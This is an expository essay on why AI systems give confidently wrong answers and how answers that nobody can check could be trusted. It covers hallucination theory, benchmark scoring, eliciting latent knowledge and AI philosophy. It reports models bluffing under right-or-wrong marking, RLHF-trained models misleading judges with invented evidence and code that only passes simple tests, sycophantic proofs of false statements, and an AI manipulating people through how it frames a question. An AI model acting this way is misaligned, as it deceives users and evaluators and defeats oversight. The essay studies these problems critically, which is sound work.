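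The theorem also has limits. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that confidence cannot rise indefinitely when inputs have a fixed range, as the brightness of a pixel does. A photograph of a penguin has the same range of possible brightness as one of a robin. A chatbot is also not a simple classifier of this kind, so the theorem doesn't predict how confident a chatbot will be about a new question. But it does show that confidence need not fall just because an input is strange.

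Less extreme changes also make confidence less reliable. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared the leading methods for estimating a classifier's uncertainty and found that calibration worsened when the data shifted away from the training distribution. More recently, AlphaFold3's confidence score did little to identify the molecules it had wrongly left in altered proteins, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning often stayed above 99 per cent until just before it lost a ring of stones.

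### Sorting statements into valid and invalid

Chatbots also make confident errors about ordinary questions. They are trained in two stages. In *pretraining*, a network learns to predict text, and the result is a *base model*. In *post-training*, developers train the base model to answer questions helpfully. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce errors even if every statement in the training text were true.

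Their argument starts from an easier task, which is to look at a statement and decide whether it is valid. Half of the statements in this task are valid ones from the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do the task if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and prove that:

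error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures the calibration of the text a model produces, not of any confidence it states. It is zero when the model produces statements above the threshold as often as they appear in the training text.

A model can make two kinds of mistake when sorting statements, and both lead to errors in writing. If it puts a false statement above the threshold, it will write that statement with at least the threshold probability. It can also put valid statements below the threshold. When δ is zero, the statements below the threshold have the same total probability in the model as in the training text. The valid ones are few, and each has only a tiny probability in the model, so false statements must make up most of that total.

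If a person never appears in the training text, the model can do no better than give each possible birthday a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364, just above that probability. The model therefore sorts every date as invalid, which is correct for the false dates and wrong for the true one. Half the test consists of true statements, so its error rate when sorting is 50 per cent. Its error rate when writing must then be at least 2 × 50 per cent − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent, which is also how often a random date is wrong.

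Other errors come from a poor model rather than a missing fact. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts, although there is only one. Language models take in text in chunks, which might be D, EEP, SEE and K here, so they don't receive the letters one by one. DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word before answering, counts correctly. Better models can get rid of this type of error, but no model, however capable, can work out a stranger's birthday without any information about it.

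### Facts that appear only once

To estimate how many such facts are missing, Kalai and colleagues use a method that Alan Turing devised. Suppose a birdwatcher's notebook lists 100 sightings, and 20 are of species that appear only once. Many single sightings suggest that many species remain unseen, and Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet in the notebook.

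If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. With a billion training examples and δ at zero, the exact theorem lowers this figure by only about one percentage point. The errors counted here involve people whose birthdays the model never saw, and the number of facts seen once indicates how many such people there are. Einstein's birthday appears in many places, and large models seldom get it wrong.

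A base model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know", but it learns to write that only as often as it appears in the training text. People usually write about someone's birthday only when they know it, so a model that imitates them will tend to state a date confidently whether or not it has the information.

The result applies to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, so we might expect strong models to do worse on recall than on reasoning. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, reports such a gap on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78 per cent on the reasoning half, but 58 and 50 per cent on the knowledge half. This is only mild support, because the halves may differ in difficulty for other reasons.

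Kalai and colleagues are right that hallucination is not inevitable, though some people conclude from results like these that it is. A program that had a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would imitate human text badly, with a large δ, but an oracle doesn't need to imitate human text well.

*Innovation* (2026) observes that an earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala treated as true only what the training documents could contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a correct proof of an open conjecture. The 2025 theorem allows any set of statements to count as errors, including the set of statements that are actually false, but nobody can draw up that set for unanswered questions.

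### What right-or-wrong marking rewards

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" much more often, but Kalai and colleagues think the way people test models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but can't lower it. If a model is asked for Kalai's birthday, for example, "30 September" has at least a small chance of earning a point, while "sometime in the autumn" earns nothing.

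Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 40, while the second guesses and gets four of them right. If only correct answers earn credit, the second scores 64 and the first 60, even though the second also gave 36 false answers. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert questions from which HLE-Diamond comes.

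They propose to put a threshold *t* in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake will cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If its chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is above zero, the score for declining, only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, the penalty for a mistake is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 80 per cent sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points. At 75 per cent the expected score is zero, and at 60 per cent it is −0.6. Under ordinary marking, the same 60 per cent guess would have an expected score of 0.6. The first of the two models above would still get 60 under the new rule, and the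 second would get 64 − 36 × 3, or −44.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some national exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues add that the test instructions should state the penalty, and that the change should be made to the main tests rather than to separate tests of hallucination. A model can't adjust how often it declines to answer to suit a penalty that isn't stated. If the question gives a confidence threshold for answering, testers can vary it and check whether the model declines more often as the threshold rises. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioural calibration*, and it doesn't require the model to state a percentage.

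This is a good explanation of why developers who compete on test scores might end up with models that bluff, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence about pretraining. The paper gives an argument about incentives and a survey of tests. It has no experiment showing that changing the marking made a model bluff less.

### What further training does to calibration

Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because its average penalty is lowest when its probabilities match the true frequencies. The penalty for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose that, for some kind of question, answer A is right 80 per cent of the time and B is right otherwise. A model that gives A a probability of 80 per cent has an average penalty of 0.50. If it gives A 99 per cent and B 1 per cent, the average rises to 0.93,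 because the penalty is much larger whenever B is right.

Suppose answer A to a certain kind of question is right 80 per cent of the time and answer B is right the other 20 per cent. If a model is rewarded simply for right answers, any probability it leaves on B lowers its expected reward. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100 per cent, even though A is still wrong one time in five.

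Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's calibration before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated before this training and noticeably less so afterward. The charts cover only one model from 2023 and one type of question, and they show the model's internal probabilities, which most users never see. Users go by the wording of an answer, and the chatbots in Full Fact's ten-week test sometimes presented old figures as current.

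Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that several post-training methods also reduce hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories that base models copy from their training text. So post-training may leave a model with fewer false answers, but with probabilities that are a worse guide to which answers are false.

### How often current models answer when they should decline

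Developers now have tests that penalise guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one that rewards correct answers, deducts points for wrong ones and does not penalise declining to answer. When Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

Version 1.1 followed in October 2026. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and models must answer them in their own words, without tools. The subjects include law, health, business and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the *hallucination rate* as:

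wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give a right one, not the share of all its answers that were false. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that on the first version of the test, GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86 per cent, against 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. But GPT-5.5 also answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly, more than any other model at the time. It gave wrong answers to 86 per cent of the remaining 43 per cent, or about 37 per cent of all the questions.

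On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 68 per cent of the questions right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it got about 22 per cent wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of 22/32, or roughly 69 per cent. Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Together with its hallucination rate, this implies that it got about 59 per cent right and about 5 per cent wrong.

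Fable 5.1 therefore got about 9 more questions right out of every 100 than Carbon did, and about 17 more wrong. Which of them is better depends on the cost of a mistake. By ordinary marking Fable 5.1 wins. The net score charges one point for a mistake, the penalty for a threshold of 50 per cent, and puts Carbon 8 points ahead. With a penalty of 3 points, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. (They took the test under a different rule, so each might have declined more often if told of the higher penalty.)

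Hallucination rates among leading models range from 4 to about 69 per cent, which suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce bluffing if they choose to. The range also shows that greater knowledge doesn't automatically reduce it. But a model can get a low rate by declining many questions, and one that declined them all would have a rate of zero. Argon had a low rate, but its net score was outside the top three, so it must have got fewer than half the questions right.

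The test's makers know the answer to every question in it. A model that properly declines to answer a question about an obscure court case may not decline when asked whether a new material will superconduct, where the problem is a doubtful inference rather than a gap in its memory.

### Training models to decline

Some test makers have begun to change how they score models. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index now gives AA-Omniscience 15 per cent of the total weight, 10 for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucination. A test in the company's Decision Index uses multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline. If developers train for scores like these, training should reward bluffing less.

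But a model that follows the threshold rule perfectly still depends on its own estimate of *p*. If it estimates a 99 per cent chance of being right when the true chance is 10 per cent, it will answer at every threshold up to 99 per cent. Training can correct such estimates on questions where the developers know the answers. The correction may not generalise to other questions, and the evidence from classifiers under distribution shift is discouraging.

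A model that is good at abstaining will still get some of its answers wrong. Carbon was right on about 93 per cent of the AA-Omniscience questions it attempted, excluding partly right answers. That is good enough for many purposes, but a person who accepted every answer would be wrong about one time in 14.

Web search fills many gaps in a model's knowledge. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test with 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-up questions. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, hallucinated in about 60 per cent of cases without search and about 30 per cent with it. On the research questions, search cut the share of wrong references from 38.6 to 7 per cent, and the share of claims that their sources did not support from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent. Unsupported claims are harder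 to notice, because a user who checks only that the source exists will miss them. Kalai and colleagues add that ordinary marking still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

### Comparing several answers

Another remedy is to check for inconsistent answers, like the three birthdays. A user or a program can ask the same question many times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and use the size of the largest group as a measure of confidence. If ten attempts produce ten different dates, nobody should believe any of them. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies that detect hallucinations through inconsistent answers, and others that find signals of a model's uncertainty in its internal activity.

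This works well for arbitrary facts, because a model with no information will usually guess a different date each time. But it misses errors that a model repeats. If DeepSeek-V3 had answered 2 on eight of its ten attempts at the DEEPSEEK question, the method would have assigned 80 per cent confidence to a wrong answer. Repeating the question also multiplies the time and money required, which matters little for a birthday but a lot for a proof that takes three days and $300 to attempt.

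### Averaging over theories

Bengio and colleagues designed their "Scientist AI" to have no goals of its own and to avoid overconfidence. One part would propose theories that could explain the data. The other would answer questions with probabilities, which it would calculate by averaging over those theories, weighting each by how plausible it is given the data.

The two leap-year rules show how this should help. Both fit every year from 1901 to 2099. Suppose the system gives them equal weight. Both rules make 2096 a leap year, so the system gives that a probability of 100 per cent. Only one makes 2100 a leap year, so the probability is 50 per cent. The system is uncertain only where the data leave the answer open, which ordinary training does not ensure.

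A reasonable system would probably give more weight to simpler theories, and "every fourth year" is simpler than the Gregorian rule. If it gave the simpler rule nine times the weight of the other, it would say with 90 per cent confidence that 2100 is a leap year. If the Gregorian rule were missing from its list of theories, it would be 100 per cent confident and wrong, because the method assigns probability only to theories on the list.

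Realistic problems also involve far too many theories to average over one by one, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to approximate the average. More computing should bring the approximation closer to the exact average. But the network could itself be confidently wrong on a question unlike those in its training, and its users would need some other way to detect the error.

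## When nobody can check the answer

Artificial Analysis can take points off for a wrong answer only because it already has the right one. Developers face the same constraint when they train a model, because training needs a score for each attempt. A program can check a proof in Lean, and the rules of Go determine who won a game. For a question such as whether a law is unjust, developers usually have to ask people what they think of the model's answer, or use a second model that predicts what people would think. The score then measures whether a judge believes the answer, and a judge can believe a false answer or reject a true one.

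### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines how this could affect a system that has more information than its judge. Its example is a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show if somebody carries out a given plan. People could use the predictions to choose plans, but some plans would tamper with the cameras, and the footage would then look fine whatever had happened.

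In the standard example, a model predicts camera footage of a vault with a diamond in it. To predict the footage well, the model has to keep track of what happens in the vault, including events that the camera misses. Information that a model uses but that its output doesn't reveal is its *latent knowledge*. To extract this knowledge, people add a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train the reporter on simple cases, where a person can watch the footage and supply the answer.

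This training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* checks the model's own representation of the vault to see whether the diamond is there. A *human simulator* works out what a person who watched the footage would believe and reports that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
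| A thief takes it | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera | The diamond | No | Yes |

If the training cases all resemble the first two rows, both reporters get a perfect score. They differ only in the third row, where the person can't tell what happened and so can't supply the right answer.

Careless labelling makes things worse. Suppose there are 10,000 training cases, and in 20 of them a thief fools both the camera and the person who writes down the answers. The human simulator matches all 10,000 answers and the direct translator only 9,980, so training favours the human simulator. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that removing every mistake would only restore the tie. The system might then settle on either policy for no apparent reason.

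This is underspecification again, as with the two leap-year rules, but the errors are harder to catch. Someone who hears that 2100 is a leap year may have a vague memory that it isn't. A human simulator's false answers are the ones its user would have given, so none of them will look odd to that user. Asking again won't help, because the user would still believe the same thing. These answers don't fit neatly into either honest error or deliberate falsehood, because the system contains the right answer but the reporter doesn't retrieve it, and this can happen without the reporter having any goal of its own.

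*Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the two reporters using Bayes nets, which are diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached. One net stands for the AI's picture of the world and another for the person's. The direct translator would map the AI's whole net onto the person's. The human simulator translates only the observations and infers the rest as the person would. The organisers say they don't know how to do direct translation, and they worry that a search for any mapping that works will find the human simulator.

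One family of proposals starts from two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator must answer the same way in both because it relies only on the footage, so training might instead reward reporters whose answers depend on what actually happened. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives this strategy an honourable mention. But an answer can depend on what happened and still be wrong. For example, a reporter that called the diamond safe only when the vault was empty would also distinguish the two worlds.

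The vault thought experiment shows that a judge's approval can't distinguish these two reporters, but it doesn't show which one real training would produce, or whether training would produce something in between.

### Learning what the judge will accept

To find out, researchers need questions they can answer but their judges can't. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a model on people's ratings. The model answered questions about long passages of text and wrote computer programs, and the judges had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. Wen and colleagues had the correct answers, so they could check the judges' decisions before and after RLHF.

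After the training, judges approved of more answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Although nobody had trained them to mislead, the models had learned to support wrong answers to the reading questions with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests a judge was likely to run.

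These models are now old, and the judges were in a hurry. A judge with a free week would have caught many more of the errors. But a week's work can't settle the questions people would most like to ask an oracle, so extra time wouldn't solve the problem for those.

*Sycophancy* is a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) measured it in mathematics with a test called *BrokenMath*. They took problems from advanced competitions held that year, altered them so that the statement to be proved was false but plausible, and asked models for proofs. GPT-5, the best of the models they tested, treated the false statement as true 29 per cent of the time.

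GPT-5 is also several generations old now. The figure has two possible explanations. The model may have been able to recognise that the statement was false but written a "proof" anyway because the user seemed to want one, or it may simply have missed the flaw. To tell which, an experimenter could ask the same model, in neutral words, whether the statement is true. If it answers correctly but still "proves" the statement when asked to, the request made the difference. If the user requires a proof in Lean, the explanation hardly matters, because the checker will reject any proof of a false statement, but ethics has no comparable checker.

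### What makes philosophy different

Many answers are only temporarily hard to check. Nobody can grade a forecast for 2040 yet, but a forecaster's predictions about next month will soon be easy to grade, and old forecasts about last year already are. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that philosophy, and especially ethics, never gets this kind of empirical feedback. People can find out how moral opinion has changed or where philosophers now agree, but that doesn't establish whether those views are true.

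Some parts of moral disputes can be checked. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written detailed forecasts about advanced AI, gives an example in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Opponents of women's rights used to argue that women shouldn't be allowed into some profession because they didn't want to enter it, but if that had been true, a ban would have been unnecessary. Other arguments predicted harm to society, and later reforms tested those predictions. Shulman says that false empirical claims invariably accompanied the moral ones. Even an AI that was good only at facts and logic could therefore refute many bad moral arguments, though it wouldn't settle disagreements between people who accept the same facts.

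Carlsmith's example of such a case is whether it is right to use pigs for medical experiments. He doubts that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practice to this question. If he is right, an oracle has no correct answer to give, except perhaps about what a particular group of people would conclude after long reflection. In principle, somebody could test that answer by letting the group reflect, but this might take decades, and people might reach different conclusions depending on who guided them.

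### Shulman's plan

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), which he wrote as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. He thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He also thinks AIs will probably come closer to the right answers than people do, even if they don't reach them.

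The second claim is only a comparison, though, so an AI could be better than people at moral questions and still usually be wrong about them.

The method he finds most promising comes from Shulman, who describes it in the interview. Developers can write rules of reasoning in ordinary English, and a model can judge whether a piece of reasoning follows them. One of Shulman's rules is to consider whether you would draw the same conclusion if the political sides were reversed. Another is to write down your hypothesis before you look at the data. Researchers would measure how each rule affects an AI's performance on questions with known answers, pick a few rules that work well, and have AIs apply them to questions that nobody can check. The rules have to be few and simple, because a long enough rulebook could just list the answers to the test questions. Shulman would also train an AI to deceive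 people while obeying the rules, and keep strengthening the rules until the AI could no longer do so.

On Shulman's figures, only about half of the studies in leading journals hold up when other researchers repeat them. Some journals now accept or reject a study before anyone has the results, so that researchers can't go looking afterwards for a pattern to report. Those studies seem to hold up about as well as they should, which is good evidence that a simple rule can make reasoning much more reliable. But this evidence comes from repeating the experiments, and nobody can test an argument about what is good by repeating an experiment.

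Bentham's Bulldog describes a larger version of the plan. Developers would build several superintelligent systems, each with its own "epistemic constitution", or general approach to forming beliefs. The constitutions might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, whether they favor intuitions about particular cases or about general principles, and how much fit with the data they allow a system to give up for a simpler theory. People would test the systems on mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the ones that did best about philosophy and trust their answers.

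The plan needs this premise:

- The differences in reasoning that decide who is right about ethics also affect who is right about checkable questions.

Some differences between systems probably affect both their test scores and their ethical judgments. A system that ignores counterexamples will do badly at mathematics, and presumably at ethics. Other differences may not affect the scores. Suppose that 100 systems are tested on forecasting and mathematics, and ten tie for first place. Six of the ten say experiments on pigs are wrong, and four say they aren't. The six give more weight to sympathy with a suffering animal. Since this made no difference to their forecasts or proofs, the tests can't settle which group is right.

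Bentham's Bulldog raises this worry himself. Reasoning well about checkable matters may mostly mean finding simple theories that fit the data, while being right about morality may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Careful reflection might only make a system's beliefs consistent, and consistent beliefs can still rest on a mistake. He replies that a superintelligence would probably lack the usual human biases, such as caring too little about a disaster because it is too big to picture. Lacking those biases would spare it some bad intuitions, but it would still need the right ones to start from.

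He adds that if even this plan fails, it is hard to see how anyone could be assured of the answers. A reader objected in the comments on Forethought's site that people could do more than extrapolate from a record of success. The reader argued that if checkable and uncheckable subjects differ in some relevant way, careful thought might show how to adjust for it. Someone, apparently Bentham's Bulldog, replied that people could also test the systems on philosophical cases where they are already confident of the answer. The reader called this an improvement but asked what method people would use to decide which answers to mark as right. The exchange ends with that question, which is a real difficulty because people would have to do philosophy to write the answer key.

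### When several systems agree

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests using several methods and trusting the answers they agree on. How strongly agreement supports an answer depends on where the systems' mistakes come from, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose five systems answer a yes-or-no question, and beforehand yes and no seem equally likely. Each system is right 80 per cent of the time on questions of this sort, independently of the others. If all five say yes, the probability that the answer is yes is:

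0.8⁵ ÷ (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) = 99.9%

Now suppose all five systems took the same intuition from the same human writing, and it determines their answer. They will always agree, but the answer will still be right only 80 per cent of the time, so asking all five is no better than asking one. In the third case, the systems make their mistakes independently, but each is right only 40 per cent of the time on this sort of question. The same formula then gives a unanimous answer an 11.6 per cent chance of being right, so a unanimous yes is strong evidence that the answer is no.

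People can look at past results to find out which of these situations they are in, but they have to guess when the answers can't be checked. The five copies of FourCastNet that all predicted a weaker Hurricane Lee were in something like the second situation, and people could find that out only by observing the hurricane itself.

Shulman is more hopeful about convergence on matters of fact. He expects that if people of different parties and countries each train an AI to predict the world accurately, the AIs will give the same answers, much as scientists of every religion agree on roughly when the dinosaurs lived. This is plausible because the AIs' predictions would all be tested against the same world and corrected when wrong. If the AIs also agreed about ethics, a sceptic could still ask what had corrected their ethical views.

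### A ladder of judges

Bentham's Bulldog describes a second route, the *escalating ladder*, which doesn't rely on checkable questions. Human philosophers grade AIs on their philosophical skill, and developers modify the AIs to improve the grades. The resulting AIs, somewhat better than most philosophers, grade the next generation, which grades the one after it. The graders judge how well an AI reasons and try to ignore whether they agree with its conclusion.

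This works only if judges at every level can recognise philosophy better than their own. Plenty of people can see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit was very good, even though they couldn't write like him. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be a bit surprising if, at some higher level, judges suddenly could no longer recognise work better than they can produce.

One commenter on his essay replied that it was not at all obvious the gap exists. It certainly varies by subject. A proof is much easier to check than to find. But confirming that a chess move is the best one takes about as much work as finding it, because a player has to consider the replies to that move and to the alternatives. Philosophical arguments may be more like chess moves. An argument is sound only if it survives every objection, and each objection may have an answer. A judge who can't think of the fatal objection will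 give the argument a high grade.

The ladder also has the vault's problem. Its first rung rewards arguments that human philosophers rate highly. An AI could earn those ratings by being good at philosophy or by predicting what philosophers admire, and either way it would then become a judge. Suppose each generation has a 5 per cent chance of passing on some persuasive but unsound habit of argument, and no later generation notices it. The chance of avoiding this for ten generations is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The true chance could be higher, since better judges might well correct their predecessors, or lower, since training optimises for whatever the judges reward. Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog about handing important decisions to AI, was also sceptical that this kind of repeated self-evaluation would work as well as it needs to.

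Bentham's Bulldog raises a different doubt, that philosophical skill might be purely formal, so the ideal follower of Kant and the ideal utilitarian would be equally good at it. The ladder could then produce ever more brilliant philosophers who never agree. He thinks this is unlikely because people seem to have real philosophical knowledge, which formal skill alone wouldn't explain. He thinks philosophers know, for example, that average utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by average welfare, is false.

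### Knowing how and being disposed to

Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, connects philosophy to how AI systems behave on questions unlike those they were trained on. People learn to apply a concept such as honesty or knowledge in ordinary cases. Philosophers then test it on strange ones, adjusting the general principle and the particular judgements until they fit together. A powerful AI will constantly meet cases that are strange by human standards, so it will have to do something similar.

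He asks for both *capability*, meaning the ability to do the sort of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, and *disposition*, meaning actually doing it. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the capability more or less by definition, because a system that is better than people at everything is better at this too. He worries more about disposition, because a superintelligence might be able to work out exactly how people would want to extend the concept of honesty and still answer according to some other concept. In terms of the vault, the system would contain the right answer, but people would still have to get it out.

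Asking people doesn't always solve this. Carlsmith's best example is manipulation. Suppose an AI can predict how a person will respond to anything it says, and has to decide whether some way of talking to them counts as manipulation. It could ask the person, but it can foresee that one explanation of the situation will get the answer "that's fine" and another will get "that's manipulation". Whichever explanation it picks, it has in effect chosen the answer, so the person's verdict isn't an independent check on the AI.

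Carlsmith doesn't think that people must solve philosophy before they build such systems. Many mistakes are harmless, such as being wrong about whether a hot dog is a sandwich, and people have always lived with serious ones. An AI also doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognise that killing everybody is forbidden. He wants developers to train models on good examples of philosophical reasoning in live situations, to use the best human judges, and to study how the models' reasoning changes when they have time to reflect. He hopes to leave many delicate questions until there are safe AIs to help with them, but he doubts that manipulation can wait, because those AIs will already be able to manipulate the people they are helping.

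### Wei Dai's doubt about general ability

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, doubts that AI will become competent at philosophy just by improving at other things. His *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* describes philosophy as what people do with confusing questions when they have no established method for answering them. He thinks a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas would probably waste an astronomical amount of value.

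Dai argues that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy does. Learning from data has an idealised mathematical theory, Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have generated the data and gives more weight to shorter ones, but philosophy has no counterpart. People also seem to make progress in the two fields by different methods, so Dai thinks it would be a suspicious coincidence if the same AI techniques worked equally well in both. He adds that cryptographers have to be very intelligent and very careful, yet in his experience most of them aren't good philosophers.

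The last point is weak. Most cryptographers have never tried to be philosophers, and Dai relies on his own view of who is good at philosophy. The philosopher Timothy Williamson takes the opposite position on the main point. He regards philosophy as a science that differs from the others no more than they differ from one another. On that view, whatever makes an AI good at mathematics and physics should help it a great deal in philosophy too.

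Slow progress is also a flawed measure of philosophy. Physics and logic were once part of philosophy, and became separate fields when people found reliable ways to study them. If this happens to every question that gets a good method, the questions that remain will always look intractable. But that doesn't make it easier to train an AI on them, because training would need the reliable method they lack.

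Dai and Carlsmith disagree less than it seems. Carlsmith's claim about capability concerns AIs that surpass people at everything. Dai can accept it and still expect a long period with systems that are superhuman at code, mathematics and science but mediocre at philosophy. Carlsmith allows for this when he says it may matter how early the capability comes. Dai's argument depends on the premise that philosophy uses some ability that checkable tasks don't exercise. The optimists must either deny this premise or explain how developers would train that ability separately.

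The pressures that shape an AI's beliefs seem to favour Dai's view. An AI that rejected quantum mechanics would soon make failed predictions, and its developers would correct it, but an AI with a false theory of ethics could apply it indefinitely, as many human societies have done. Commercial training might make this worse, because a company that rewards a model for serving its users could also be rewarding it for believing that serving them is always right.

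### Does skill on checkable questions carry over?

Nobody can directly observe how well a system does on uncheckable questions, because scoring it would require the correct answers. All the evidence has to come from analogies and substitutes.

The optimists' favourite analogy is human evolution. Natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction, not correct answers to philosophical puzzles, yet it produced a general ability to reason. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people used this ability to discover philosophical truths. AI training might produce the same ability, even if it aims at something else. Bentham's Bulldog adds that people know many things they can't verify, such as that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago, made soup and vanished.

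Some of the examples are much stronger than others. The leprechaun belief follows from a general picture of the world that people have tested in countless other ways. A commenter pointed out that people likewise believe another of his examples, that stars still exist after they pass beyond the visible universe, because well-tested physics implies it. These cases support trusting an answer that follows from a tested theory, even when nobody can check the answer itself. That covers much of what people might ask about physics or medicine, but not ethics, where the theories have not passed such tests. The only evidence that people got the philosophical discoveries right is that people now think so.

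Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' answers to philosophical questions above those of most undergraduates and below those of doctoral students. If this rating is right, general training has produced some philosophical skill. But the models were also trained on an enormous amount of philosophy, and the rating is one person's impression of how good the answers look, which is what training on approval would improve most.

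The best substitute for checking is to hide answers that already exist. Researchers choose their system without using the answers, then see whether it was right. Wen and colleagues did this with their hurried judges and found that the judges' approval was a poor guide to correctness. Shulman proposes a much more ambitious test, in which an AI would receive only what people knew in 1900 and try to anticipate quantum mechanics. A system that passed would have shown that its way of reasoning can reach correct conclusions beyond the evidence it was given.

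He also explains why such tests will be scarce. There has been only one history, and researchers can't generate more of them the way they can generate millions of games of Go. Its big events are also connected. If developers adjust an AI to do better on quantum mechanics, they give it a strong hint about nuclear weapons, so that question is no longer a fair test. For moral questions, history provides no hidden answer to check against. Someone could give an AI the writings of 1700 and ask whether slavery was wrong, and nearly everyone would now mark the answer with confidence, but they would be using the moral views of the present.

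## Limits that greater ability does not remove

Many of the failures described so far may become rarer as AI systems improve, but any reasoner would fail on some questions. Nobody can forecast certain physical systems far ahead. For any system that judges computer programs, somebody can write a program that it can't judge correctly. Some forecasts also change the events they are about.

### Weather a month ahead

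In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant. If it could also analyse all this information, he wrote, nothing would be uncertain to it. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that even a mind with unlimited thinking power could not reach this certainty if it had to obey the laws of physics. Their main reason is that in *chaotic* systems, small uncertainties about the present grow exponentially with time.

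Suppose a forecaster's error in measuring temperature is 0.1 degrees, errors double every two days, and a forecast is useless once its error reaches 3.2 degrees. The error gets there after five doublings, or ten days. (Real weather simulations also become useless after about ten days, according to Heninger and Johnson, when the historical climate of a place is a better guide.) In general:

useful days = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error)

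If forecast errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times finer would extend the forecast by about 20 days, because a thousandfold improvement offsets about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Another 20 days would require measurements a thousand times finer again. The two-day doubling time is an illustration, but in every chaotic system the range of the forecast grows only with the logarithm of the measurements' precision.

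A smarter forecaster could find a better theory or make fewer calculation errors. But instruments have limited precision, heat makes atoms move, and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out perfect measurements even in theory. In a chaotic system, uncertainty at the scale of atoms can affect visible motion surprisingly soon.

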